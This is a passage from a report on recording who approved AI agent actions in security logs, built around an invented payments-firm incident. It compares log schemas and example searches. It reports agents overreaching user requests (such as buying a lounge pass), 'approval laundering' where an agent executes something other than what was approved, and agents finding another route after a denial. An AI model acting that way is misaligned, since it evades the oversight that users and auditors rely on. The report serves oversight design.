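An experiment can measure influence more directly by comparing decisions made with and without advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 228 US critical care physicians. They read descriptions of difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give.

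Each physician received one of three kinds of AI advice, except on one randomly chosen case, which they decided without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand. The table shows how often the physicians chose an optimal treatment and how often they would have chosen one if they had always followed the advice.

| Advice | Physicians' choices that were optimal | If they had always followed the advice |
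|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself, and significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. But physicians did not do significantly better with any kind of advice than with none.

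An AI's influence is hard to infer from a log. When physicians saw an AI recommendation, they chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions. Without advice, they chose the treatment the AI would have recommended in 8.0%. So perhaps three in ten of the apparent acceptances would have happened anyway, and nothing in a log could show which ones.

A log would also miss much of the influence on the other decisions. Many physicians chose a treatment one step away from the recommendation, such as slightly more fluid. They did this about a third of the time both with and without advice, so a simple count would not reveal any effect. But when the recommendation was good, the rate fell from 48.7% to 21.3% with advice, and when it was poor, the rate rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, although the rise could be due to chance. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and suggest that poor recommendations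 prompted physicians to reconsider the case and choose a better treatment. Only seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder, so this explanation is less certain than the pattern in the choices.

The physicians made decisions about written cases, and security analysts may respond differently. A firm could run a similar experiment in training exercises by hiding the assistant's proposal in a random share of alerts, or by asking analysts to enter their own decision before seeing the proposal. Comparing decisions made with and without the proposal would let the firm estimate how much the assistant changes its analysts' decisions in general. It wouldn't show whether Ruiz would have disabled the same twelve accounts without the proposal at 02:14.

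## Recording who had the final say

In the constructed incident, the log may never show whether the assistant's proposal changed Ruiz's mind, but it can show that Ruiz's click let the proposal take effect. The final authority field records the person or policy behind that decision, which a reader can't work out from the origin or the influence mode.

The examples in this table come from the same constructed firm.

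| Who or what decided | Example | What the entry should name |
|---|---|---|
| A person, for one action | Ruiz approves disabling `billing-export` | Ruiz |
| A person, for a batch | Ruiz approves twelve accounts with one click | Ruiz and the list of twelve |
| A threshold set earlier | The playbook blocks any subnet when the assistant's confidence is at least 0.80 | The rule, its version and the person who approved it |
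| Another AI | A reviewing model approves the assistant's proposal | The model, the policy that lets it approve, and the person who approved that policy |

When a reviewing model approves a proposal, it does so under a policy that someone at the firm chose, so the log entry should name that policy as the final authority. The entry should also name the model and its version, so that an investigator who finds a bad approval can tell which version gave it.

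When a threshold triggers a change automatically, nobody judges that particular change. The person who approved the rule was judging a kind of action, perhaps with a small office network in mind. Months later, the rule might trigger that action on a subnet full of payment servers.

### What to store with each approval

The log should contain at least the approver, the time, the exact arguments approved, what the screen displayed, the policy version and the expiry. For the constructed incident, the entries could look like this:

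```
02:14  disabled account: billing-export
       final authority:   ruiz
       approved:          02:14:15, one click for 12 accounts (batch b-118)
       arguments:         list of 12 accounts, hash 4c0d...
       executed:          billing-export, which is on the list
       displayed:         "Disable 12 accounts?", names behind a link
       policy:            permission policy, version 5
       valid until:       02:19:15
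       evidence:          confirmation in the assistant's window

02:16  changed firewall rule: blocked a subnet
       final authority:   permission policy, version 5, rule 12
       rule approved:     okafor, 2026-03-03
       rule condition:    assistant's confidence at least 0.80
       value that night:  0.86
       displayed:         nothing
       valid until:       no end date
```

The approved and executed arguments need separate lines because they can differ. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which a user approves one action and the agent executes another. If the log kept only the executed arguments, the user would appear to have approved them.

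Firms can easily forget to save what the screen displayed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the script contains run. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products now in use show a raw command on a single line. In the entry above, the list of twelve accounts could suggest that Ruiz read twelve names, but the "displayed" line shows that Ruiz would have had to open a link to see them.

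An expiry time prevents an approval given at 02:14 from covering the same action at 05:00. In the design by Fatouros and colleagues, every request carries an object that lists its permissions and when they expire, and the software rejects any request that lacks this object. Standing rules need an end date as well. Okafor's rule has none, so it would still apply after the network team moved the payment servers.

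The log should also link each refusal to whatever the agent tries next. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another approach after somebody denies a request. That is often useful, but the person may have objected to the goal rather than the method. If Ruiz refused to disable an account and the assistant then changed the account's password, an investigator would need to see both events together.

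An approval also has to come before the action takes effect. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late". They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Traces of what an agent did were clearly visible in 37, but the placement of checkpoints was clearly visible in only 6. They chose documents with a lot of technical detail, so a typical document may explain even less.

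### A confirmation and a grant

In the last line of the 02:14 entry, "confirmation" means a click or reply that the agent's own interface logged, whereas a grant comes from the authorization server. Both can carry Ruiz's name, but a faulty or compromised harness could log a click that nobody made, and the investigator could check it only against the harness's own record.

The AIMS draft, as Zhao quotes it, says that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and that the agent has to bind them to a grant from the authorization server. The draft acknowledges that cases where an agent consults the user in the middle of a task may need further design work.

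A grant can still be too broad to show who approved a particular action. The token in the earlier example let the assistant disable accounts in general, without specifying these twelve. The payments firm also has a confirmation that mentions the twelve accounts, but nothing on the authorization server connects Ruiz to them.

The firm could fix this by having the server ask Ruiz at the time. One existing method is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA, which would work roughly like this:

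1. The assistant asks the authorization server for permission and names Ruiz as the approver.
2. The server sends a prompt to a device that Ruiz has registered, typically a phone.
3. Ruiz approves or refuses on that device, and the server records the answer.
4. If Ruiz approves, the server issues a token to the assistant.

Auth0's version of CIBA, described in *User Authorization with CIBA*, allows between 1 and 300 seconds for an answer. It also limits the prompt's message to 64 characters, because the message is meant to help people match the prompt to the request on their other screen. That is enough room for "Disable 12 service accounts, batch b-118" but not for the twelve names. Such a grant is better evidence that Ruiz approved something, but on its own it may be poor evidence of what Ruiz saw. The firm would still have to save the list and record where Ruiz could read it.

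Zhao also offers a short proof that confirmations aren't enough. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action and its arguments, and only the operator's own software records those approvals. The software could write the same records even if nobody approved anything. An auditor would see the same log in both cases, so no sound rule would let the auditor conclude from it that the operator followed its policy.

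The proof assumes that any approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's holder. That would be false if someone stole the holder's phone and used it to approve an action.

### One claim about email, checked against five sets of records

Zhao uses the hypothetical law firm from the earlier sections to show how this distinction can decide an audit. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't check this claim because it doesn't specify a policy, a period or any records.

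The auditable version of the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash before the email goes out. The auditor can use the agent's log, the authorization server's grant log, and the mail gateway's delivery log.

The claim can receive one of three verdicts:

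- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every such email and that each one met P-7.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish at least one violation. If the violation is a missing grant, the log of grants must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these applies, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Zhao then gives the auditor five different states of the evidence.

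| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which let it email any address and include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings don't show which emails went out |
| B | Email `tx-19`, with a grant approved at 10:02:11, delivery at 10:02:15, and three logs that agree on the recipient and attachment | This email met P-7 |
| C | Email `tx-23` to a press address, with a confirmation in the chat window but no grant in a complete log | This email violated P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
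| D | Email `tx-31`, with no grant named in the agent's log, and a gap in the server's log because the firm lost that hour in a storage migration | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A fourth email in the gateway's log that is missing from the agent's signed log and has no matching grant | Undecidable for this email, because a person may have used the same account |

A single email is enough to contradict the claim, but State B falls well short of supporting it. To support it, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in March in the same way.

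The firm could fairly object to the verdict in state C, because a user called Alvarez apparently clicked to confirm `tx-23`, so a person may well have approved it in the ordinary sense. But the auditor is checking the claim about P-7, which requires a grant. The record shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under Alvarez's account, not whether Alvarez meant to send the document to the press. Because the verdict depends on the wording of the claim, Zhao requires the firm and the auditor to agree on it before anyone reads the records.

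States C and D look similar because neither email has a grant in the surviving records. In state C the server's log is complete, so no grant existed. In state D the grant may have disappeared with the lost hour, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. This seems right, but it favors careless firms, since a firm that loses its logs will be found in violation less often. Zhao partly addresses this by reporting the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty.

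Zhao hasn't yet tested the method.

### What coding tools require and what they record

Software teams face the same problem whenever an agent writes code that someone has to approve. Farrag and Saber compared four coding tools using 121 documents they collected in August 2026, and revised the analysis in September. They checked the documents for information on nine events in a code change, from assigning the task to deploying the result.

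They began with a single scale that classed each check as enforced, advised or absent. This didn't work for one of Cursor's products, so they instead asked separately whether the software refuses to continue until the check has happened and whether a person performs it. The grid below gives some of their examples.

| | A person performs the check | Software performs the check |
|---|---|---|
| **The software won't continue without it** | A colleague's approval, where the team has made it a requirement | Cursor's agent approves changes below a set level of risk |
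| **The software continues anyway** | The documentation advises people to review changes before merging | Cursor's Bugbot reviews every proposed change and flags problems |

The Cursor product in the upper right rates the risk of a proposed change. It can approve changes that meet the team's criteria and fall below the team's maximum risk, but withholds approval if an AI reviewer has reported something that needs a person's attention. Cursor says the product doesn't replace a full code review.

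Cursor's agent assesses the content of a change before approving it, whereas older bots follow fixed rules. On September 1, GitHub announced that administrators could let its AI reviewer approve changes too, with the option off by default. In both cases the final authority is a setting that a person chose earlier, so a log that contains only the approval omits the most important part, which is that setting.

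Having a person in the upper row doesn't guarantee much either. By default, GitHub won't run automated workflows on an agent's proposed change until someone with write access clicks a button. Farrag and Saber observe that a user who clicks without reading passes the same check as one who reads.

Providers' terms often make the user responsible for checking what the AI produces. Yet Farrag and Saber's most important finding is that, across all 36 combinations of tool and event, no documented artifact shows that the user did so. The artifacts show only that somebody or something acted.

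This claim is about documentation, like those that other readers refuted, but it is more credible because a third coder reread the vendors' pages and did not overturn it. It is also plausible because reading a change leaves no natural trace, and a compulsory "I have read this" box would mostly record that someone ticked it, whether or not they had read the change.

Some evidence from projects supports this. Farrag and Saber cite a study in which Peralta and colleagues inspected 717 agent-written changes by hand. Among the changes that projects accepted, 15.4% had explicit involvement from a reviewer and 5.5% had no visible interaction, though someone may have read the latter without commenting.

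### Approval without attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without checking it properly. The assistant's proposals may be right so often that Ruiz stops looking for the wrong ones. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of this tendency. Zhao notes that a log of confirmations isn't evidence that they are aware of it.

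Even before agents existed, few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing software, according to research summarized in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Agents show users far more prompts. In 80 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined, users had let the agent act without asking, and some said the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

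In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant during a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action, and they approved 40% of the overreaching requests.

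Some of those approvals were considered. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travelers might welcome. Only 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet. A log would record considered and careless approvals the same way.

### What timing, edits and rejections can suggest

Since nobody can log attention, firms may look for signs of it in how approvers behave.

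| Signal | What it may suggest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Very short decision times | The approver doesn't read the proposals | The approver had already investigated the case |
| Almost no edits | The approver accepts whatever appears | The proposals are good, or the tool makes editing awkward |
| Almost no rejections | Approval has become a habit | The assistant is usually right |

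A short decision time doesn't by itself show that the approver was careless. The people in Yan's experiment who decided on every action took about eight seconds per action (142 seconds in total) and still refused about 60% of the overreaching actions. A few seconds can be enough to assess one short description in plain language. Nine seconds for twelve accounts is much harder to defend, unless Ruiz had already investigated them. A long decision time can be just as misleading, because the approver may have been on the phone instead of reviewing the action.

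Rejection rates can create false confidence. Of the 18 actions, 7 (39%) went beyond the task, but Yan's averages imply that the same group refused only about 27% of everything they saw. That 27% would still look vigilant in a monthly report. A rejection rate means little unless the firm also knows how many proposals deserved rejection, which it doesn't know on a normal working night.

An edit is stronger evidence than a click, since it shows that the person engaged with at least the part they changed. They may still not have read the rest. For example, an analyst could correct one address in a firewall rule and miss that the rule covers the wrong network.

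Such signals do seem to carry some information over many decisions. Farrag and Saber cite research on three open-source projects in which components had more defects after release when reviewers had participated little in reviewing their changes. But that pattern can't show whether any one reviewer was paying attention.

A firm could learn more by putting proposals it knows to be wrong into training exercises and counting how many each analyst catches. The firm would then know how many proposals should have been rejected, which the rejection rate alone doesn't show. If Ruiz caught nine out of ten, an investigator would have some reason to trust Ruiz's approvals in general, but no proof that Ruiz understood the batch at 02:14. Turning any of these measures into a target would be unwise, because analysts who need more rejections can easily produce them.

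### Approving every action or a limited batch

Approving every action separately gives a person the chance to stop each one. In the constructed incident, eleven of the accounts might be unimportant and the twelfth might run the payment exports. Ruiz would be more likely to notice `billing-export` on a screen of its own than in a list behind a link. Separate approvals also make the record simpler, with one decision for each effect.

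The case for batches is that people can't keep approving every action individually. Zhao argues that requiring this may invite automation bias, and recommends that a person approve a limited batch through the authorization server instead. P-7 works this way, since one grant may list several documents for one recipient, and an auditor can still check each email against the list. A batch also lets the approver see the combined effect of the actions. Disabling any one of the twelve accounts might look harmless, and only the full list might show that payments would stop.

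Yan's results complicate the argument about fatigue, because people who saw fewer prompts weren't noticeably stricter. In a second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to participants for approval, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. But the session lasted about eleven minutes, so it can't show what happens after hundreds of prompts.

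A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. The main reason was that they approved two-thirds of the overreach the assistant asked them about, rather than that their rules let too much through automatically. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

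This is a warning about broad standing rules, but it doesn't test the batches Zhao recommends. "Ask before spending money" covers an unlimited number of future actions, while a grant under P-7 names the recipient and every file. Ruiz's approval also covers a fixed list of twelve accounts, so it is easier to check than a rule such as "the assistant may disable suspicious accounts".

Firms can also reduce the number of decisions without asking people to approve more of them at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, which limits what it can reach, cut permission prompts by 84%. This approach depends on someone having set the limits correctly. For actions the sandbox allows, the log should name the sandbox policy as the final authority. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found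 that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to constant prompts, an AI reviewer that users may have little or no control over.

For most security teams, a mixture seems best. Shi and DiFranzo suggest focusing human attention on actions that are consequential, hard to reverse or uncertain, or that affect people other than the one delegating the work. At the payments firm, Ruiz could approve eleven accounts as a named batch with a five-minute expiry, then decide on `billing-export` separately, with an on-screen note that payments depend on it.

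## Fitting the fields into security log formats

The action records shown so far use field names chosen for readability. A security team can't search them together with the firm's other logs unless every product uses the same names or something translates them. In the constructed incident, the assistant's harness, the authorization server, the gateway, the account service, the playbook and the firewall may each log part of what happened. If Ruiz appears as `sub` in one log, `user` in another and `ActorUsername` in a third, a search on one field will miss most of the night's events.

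AI makes this worse by adding more products. VentureBeat lists model gateways, agent runtimes, retrieval systems and policy engines among the parts that now surround a language model, and notes that much of their telemetry crosses product boundaries. A shared way of sending records doesn't solve the problem. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means.

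### Four formats and their current versions

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a shared vocabulary for security events. Every event belongs to a class, such as Account Change or API Activity. A profile adds the same group of attributes to several classes. Splunk's *Elevating Security* explains that an analyst can then search for every event with a given profile, whatever its class.

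According to AWS, version 1.8.0 of the schema came out on March 16, 2026, and introduced a profile called `ai_operation`. Version 1.9.0 is in development. In the copy of the schema that Tenzir publishes, the profile has two attributes, `ai_model` (recommended) and `message_context` (optional). Tenzir's entry for `ai_model` requires a provider and a name but only recommends a version. The `message_context` object holds a conversation identifier, token counts and the AI's role, which comes from a fixed list that includes assistant, tool, agent and orchestrator.

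The profile also applies to only a few kinds of event. lmodel's *AiOperationProfile*, a conversion of the 1.9.0 development version, lists only API Activity, Datastore Activity and Process Activity. It omits Account Change, the obvious class for a disabled account, so those events have no standard place to record which model was involved.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI started in April 2024 with calls to language models. They have since grown to cover agents, tool calls and quality evaluation (Greptime, 2026). In June 2026 the project moved them to their own repository. Wang found that on August 21 they still had "Development" status and no official release. A copy of the repository's front page shows no releases and has only "TODO" in place of the address that identifies the schema. A product can therefore follow the newest conventions without a release number to cite.

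Microsoft Sentinel, a service for collecting and searching security logs, has a schema for agent events (version 0.1.0). The schema covers model calls, tool use and communication between agents, but its only mandatory fields are the ones that all Sentinel schemas share, such as the start time and the product. A valid agent event can therefore leave out the model's name.

The Agent Observability Standard (AOS) comes from OWASP, the software security nonprofit. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* describes how to write agent activity as OCSF API Activity events. The agent goes in `actor.user`, with the type "AI Agent", and most details about the model and the current step go in `unmapped`, which OCSF provides for data that has no standard attribute. The examples declare OCSF version 1.0.0, so they don't use the newer `ai_operation` profile.

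### The five fields in each format

| Field | OCSF 1.8.0 with `ai_operation` | OpenTelemetry | Sentinel agent events 0.1.0 | OWASP AOS, as OCSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | `actor`, `message_context.service`, `message_context.ai_role_id` | `gen_ai.agent.id`, but no `gen_ai` attribute for the person | `ActorUsername`, `SrcAgentId`, `TargetAgentId` | `actor.user` for the agent, but no person in the examples |
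| Model identity | `ai_model.name`, `ai_model.uid`, `ai_model.version`, but no configuration | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model`, and parts of the configuration, such as `gen_ai.system_instructions` | `ModelName` and some sampling settings, but no model version | `unmapped.aos.context.model.id` |
| Context identifier | `message_context.uid` | `gen_ai.conversation.id`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | `EventSessionId`, `EventRequestId` | `unmapped.aos.step.id`, `unmapped.aos.step.turn_id`, and a session identifier whose place varies |
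| Influence mode | None | None | None | None in the examples |
| Final authority | None in the profile | None | None | None in the examples |

The AI company TinyFish argues that OpenTelemetry's conventions identify the software that ran but not the delegation that started it, and that no attribute records whether policy permitted a tool call or a person approved it. *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of attributes, supports this, with 50 current names and none for an approver, a permission or a delegating user. A firm can add OpenTelemetry's general `user.id` attribute to name Ruiz, but that wouldn't show whether Ruiz made the request, approved the action or only owned the session. The new repository may have gained attributes since the move. Wang's August description of it includes planning and memory operations that the older list lacks, but no approvals.

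The four formats don't all identify the model well. Sentinel has a column for the random seed but none for the model's version, and only OpenTelemetry records the requested model separately from the model that answered. None of the formats has a field for a hash of the whole configuration.

The claim also understates what Sentinel can record about delegation. One row can identify a person, the agent that made a call and the agent that received it, which is more than the firm's ordinary log records. A longer chain needs several rows, and somebody has to join them.

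Outside its AI profile, OCSF partly covers final authority. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)* lists general objects for the result of an authorization and for the policies that apply. These could show that a service allowed the firewall change under version 5 of the firm's policy, but that wouldn't show that somebody approved the change or what the approver saw.

The claim holds everywhere for influence mode, even though some products can record approvals. Microsoft documents an agent that logs its approval decisions, tool calls and model calls, but it writes them to a general table called `customEvents`. An analyst who searches only the shared agent schema won't find them.

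### The two actions as OCSF records

For the payments firm, OCSF seems the best format for storing action records, since it already covers accounts, networks and ordinary API calls. OpenTelemetry fits better inside the harness, where it can describe each model call in detail, and the firm can convert the data it wants to keep to OCSF. A firm that already uses Sentinel could reasonably keep its schema and put the missing fields in `AdditionalFields`, a column for extra key-value pairs.

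Like the incident, the records below and their date are invented. The attributes under `unmapped.firm_ext` are the firm's own extension, and the rest are standard.

The first record covers one of the twelve accounts that Ruiz approved at 02:14. The records for the other eleven would differ in the account and the request identifier.

```json
{
  "time": 1788833656000,
  "category_uid": 6,
  "class_uid": 6003,
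  "activity_id": 3,
  "type_uid": 600303,
  "severity_id": 1,
  "status_id": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "version": "1.8.0",
    "profiles": ["ai_operation"],
    "product": { "name": "Tool gateway", "vendor_name": "Example Payments" },
    "correlation_uid": "r-5107"
  },
  "actor": {
    "user": { "name": "ruiz" },
    "app_uid": "security-assistant-07"
  },
  "api": { "operation": "disable_account" },
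  "src_endpoint": { "hostname": "assistant.payments.example" },
  "resources": [
    { "name": "billing-export", "type": "service account" }
  ],
  "ai_model": {
    "ai_provider": "Example AI",
    "name": "examplemodel",
    "uid": "examplemodel-2026-08-19",
    "version": "2026-08-19"
  },
  "message_context": {
    "uid": "c-2207",
    "ai_role_id": 4,
    "service": { "uid": "security-assistant-07" }
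  },
  "unmapped": {
    "firm_ext": {
      "origin": {
        "type": "agent_for_named_person",
        "subject": "ruiz",
        "actor": "security-assistant-07"
      },
      "model_requested": "examplemodel-latest",
      "configuration": "e19d...",
      "verdict": "v-3391",
      "influence_mode": "suggested_and_accepted",
      "batch": "b-118",
      "proposal_shown": "2026-09-08T02:14:06Z",
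      "final_authority": {
        "type": "person",
        "name": "ruiz",
        "approved": "2026-09-08T02:14:15Z",
        "valid_until": "2026-09-08T02:19:15Z",
        "arguments_hash": "4c0d...",
        "displayed": "Disable 12 accounts?",
        "policy": "permission-policy, version 5",
        "evidence": "confirmation"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The second record covers the firewall change at 02:16.

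```json
{
  "time": 1788833763000,
  "category_uid": 6,
  "class_uid": 6003,
  "activity_id": 3,
  "type_uid": 600303,
  "severity_id": 1,
  "status_id": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "version": "1.8.0",
    "profiles": ["ai_operation"],
    "product": { "name": "Response playbook", "vendor_name": "Example Payments" },
    "correlation_uid": "r-5121"
  },
  "actor": {
    "user": { "name": "svc-playbook" },
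    "app_uid": "response-playbook"
  },
  "api": { "operation": "block_subnet" },
  "src_endpoint": { "hostname": "playbook.payments.example" },
  "resources": [
    { "name": "core-firewall", "type": "firewall" },
    { "name": "198.51.100.0/24", "type": "subnet" }
  ],
  "ai_model": {
    "ai_provider": "Example AI",
    "name": "examplemodel",
    "uid": "examplemodel-2026-08-19",
    "version": "2026-08-19"
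  },
  "message_context": {
    "uid": "c-2207",
    "ai_role_id": 4,
    "service": { "uid": "security-assistant-07" }
  },
  "unmapped": {
    "firm_ext": {
      "origin": {
        "type": "agent",
        "subject": "none",
        "actor": "security-assistant-07",
        "through": "response-playbook"
      },
      "model_requested": "examplemodel-latest",
      "configuration": "e19d...",
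      "verdict": "v-3391",
      "influence_mode": "applied_automatically",
      "final_authority": {
        "type": "policy",
        "name": "permission-policy, version 5",
        "rule": "12",
        "approved_by": "okafor",
        "approved": "2026-03-03",
        "valid_until": "none",
        "condition": "confidence >= 0.80",
        "value": 0.86,
        "displayed": "nothing"
      }
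    }
  }
}
```

The `time` field is in milliseconds since the start of 1970, according to MongoDB, whose database can write audit records in this format. Class 6003 is API Activity, activity 3 is an update, and `type_uid` combines the two. In `message_context`, role 4 means an agent. According to Tenzir's page on that object, it must also include an `application` or a `service`, so a record with only the conversation identifier would be invalid. Both records name the assistant in `service`, so one search can find everything the assistant took part in, even when the playbook made the call.

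Logging the disabled account as API Activity is a compromise, because existing alerts for disabled accounts probably match Account Change events and would miss this record. The account service should therefore keep writing its usual Account Change event and copy `r-5107` into it, so that an analyst who starts from either event can find the other.

### Two searches

A firm might want to know whether a model version it has barely used is already changing important systems without approval. This search, in one dialect of SQL, finds automatic changes to critical systems by a model version that first appeared in the past week:

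```sql
WITH first_seen AS (
  SELECT ai_model.uid AS model, MIN(time) AS first_time
  FROM events
  WHERE ai_model.uid IS NOT NULL
  GROUP BY ai_model.uid
)
SELECT e.time, e.ai_model.uid, r.name, e.metadata.correlation_uid
FROM events AS e
JOIN first_seen AS f ON f.model = e.ai_model.uid
CROSS JOIN UNNEST(e.resources) AS r
JOIN critical_systems AS c ON c.name = r.name
WHERE e.unmapped.firm_ext.influence_mode = 'applied_automatically'
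  AND f.first_time >= @week_start
  AND e.time >= @week_start
```

The first part finds the earliest event for each model version. The rest keeps automatic changes from the past week whose target is on the firm's list of critical systems. The query would return the firewall change at 02:16 if `examplemodel-2026-08-19` had first appeared that week. A search on the requested name would miss the change if the alias `examplemodel-latest` had first appeared before then. Replacing `ai_model.uid` with the configuration hash would find new prompts and tool definitions.

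Besides the record, the search depends on how long the firm keeps its logs and on its list of critical systems. If the firm deletes its logs after seven days, every version will look new. If it builds the list from the outdated wiki page, the payment subnet will be missing, but the search can still find the change if the firewall is on the list, because the record names both.

The other search looks for large batches that somebody accepted very quickly. It uses Sentinel's query language and assumes that the firm has copied the extension's fields into `AdditionalFields`:

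```
_Im_AgentEvent(starttime=ago(7d), endtime=now())
| extend Mode     = tostring(AdditionalFields.influence_mode),
         Batch    = tostring(AdditionalFields.batch),
         Shown    = todatetime(AdditionalFields.proposal_shown),
         Accepted = todatetime(AdditionalFields.approved)
| where Mode == "suggested_and_accepted" and isnotempty(Batch)
| summarize Actions = dcount(EventRequestId),
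            Seconds = datetime_diff('second', min(Accepted), min(Shown))
         by Batch, ActorUsername
| where Actions >= 5 and Seconds < 2 * Actions
```

`_Im_AgentEvent` searches all the agent logs that Sentinel has converted to its schema. The query returns batches of at least five actions that took less than two seconds per action. Ruiz's batch of twelve actions in nine seconds would match. The two-second limit is arbitrary, and a match is only a reason to ask what Ruiz had looked at beforehand.

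### Renamed attributes

Both searches return nothing, rather than an error, when a product writes the data under another name. Groves (2026), a Datadog engineer, warns in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that mismatched names silently produce zeros on dashboards. A zero is especially easy to misread in security, where it's often the result people hope for.

OpenTelemetry has renamed several attributes. The provider's name moved from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, and one value changed from `xai` to `x_ai`. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, existing software that follows version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old names by default and offer the newer ones through a setting. Two tools can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry's instructions and still write different names.

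Some software writes both the old and new attribute names. Groves mentions LiteLLM, which connects applications to many model providers and does this for the provider attribute. This keeps old searches working, but somebody eventually has to remove the duplicates. Translating old names when records arrive is tidier, but it requires knowing which version each record uses. OCSF and Sentinel both have a field for the schema version. With OpenTelemetry, the firm should also record the version of the software that produced the data, at least until the new repository has a release.

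### Sampling and rare events

Sampling is especially risky for rare events. Suppose a tracing system keeps a random 5% of traces and the playbook changes the firewall three times in a month, each time in a separate trace. The chance that the system keeps none of those three traces is about 86%.

A smarter sampler may not help if it decides when a trace begins. OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that software should provide at the start of the span for creating an agent, because they can matter for sampling: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. At that point nobody knows which model will respond or whether its verdict will block a subnet. A sampler that decides at the end can keep the traces that changed something, but it has to hold every trace in memory until it ends. It's simpler to send action records to the security log by a route that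 never samples.

### Free text where a search needs a fixed value

The searches above match influence modes exactly, so if one team writes "applied_automatically", another "auto" and a third "no approval needed", the first search will find only the first team's changes. The same problem can occur with the `EventType` field in Sentinel's schema, for which Microsoft deliberately set no fixed values because agents can do so many different things. That is sensible for a field that describes any operation, but influence mode has only a few values, so the firm can reject records that use any other.

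OCSF handles this well by giving the AI's role a number from a fixed list, with 0 for unknown and 99 for anything not listed, and a separate text label for people to read. Software can still get fixed values wrong. Groves found that OpenLIT, which he otherwise rates highly, writes `gemini` where the conventions specify `gcp.gemini`. Another framework, Spring AI, uses the right names but sends every number as text. If the firm's batch sizes arrived that way, a simple text comparison would rank a batch of 9 above a batch of 12.

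### Fields lost in conversion

Conversion can also remove fields. According to Groves, adapters for two monitoring tools, Langfuse and OpenInference, strip OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai` attributes and write the data under their own names. Even a careful converter must handle fields that have no equivalent in the destination. If it maps OCSF's `ai_model.name` to Sentinel's `ModelName` and drops the version, all versions of `examplemodel` become indistinguishable, and a search for new versions will never return anything. The firm can avoid this by putting the full dated name in `ModelName`. Tenzir's guide to converting logs for Sentinel includes a step for preserving unmapped fields.

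A field with a similar name but a different meaning can cause worse mistakes than a missing field. In OCSF, an "agent" is monitoring software installed on a computer, such as a backup tool or an intrusion detector, as the description in lmodel shows. A converter that copied OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.agent.id` into that object would list the security assistant among the firm's sensors. A search for AI activity would then miss the assistant, and the sensor count would be one too high.

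A search can miss data even within one format. OWASP's own three examples put the session identifier in three different places: `unmapped.aos.context.session.id`, `actor.session.uid` and `unmapped.aos.agent_context.session.id`. A firm that adopts the standard should choose one.

Groves recommends reading the raw output and checking it with Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that compares attributes with the official list. The firm's extension isn't on that list, and a check at the source can't show what a later converter removes. After each update, the firm can guard against such losses by sending a test record, with every field filled in, through the whole pipeline and comparing what arrives with what it sent. Keeping the original record beside the converted one takes more storage, but it lets the firm repair a bad conversion months later.

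## Testing whether the record is complete and true

A test record that arrives with every field intact shows that the pipeline works, but not that every real action enters it or that the entries are accurate. In the constructed incident, the firm could have a perfectly preserved log that omits the firewall change, because the playbook never wrote an entry for it.

That log would have integrity (assurance that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them) but not completeness (assurance that it records every action). The software can also write a false entry, which careful storage will then preserve.

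### What protects a log from later changes

Firms can protect a log in several ways, and often combine them.

| Protection | How it works | What it can show | What it leaves open |
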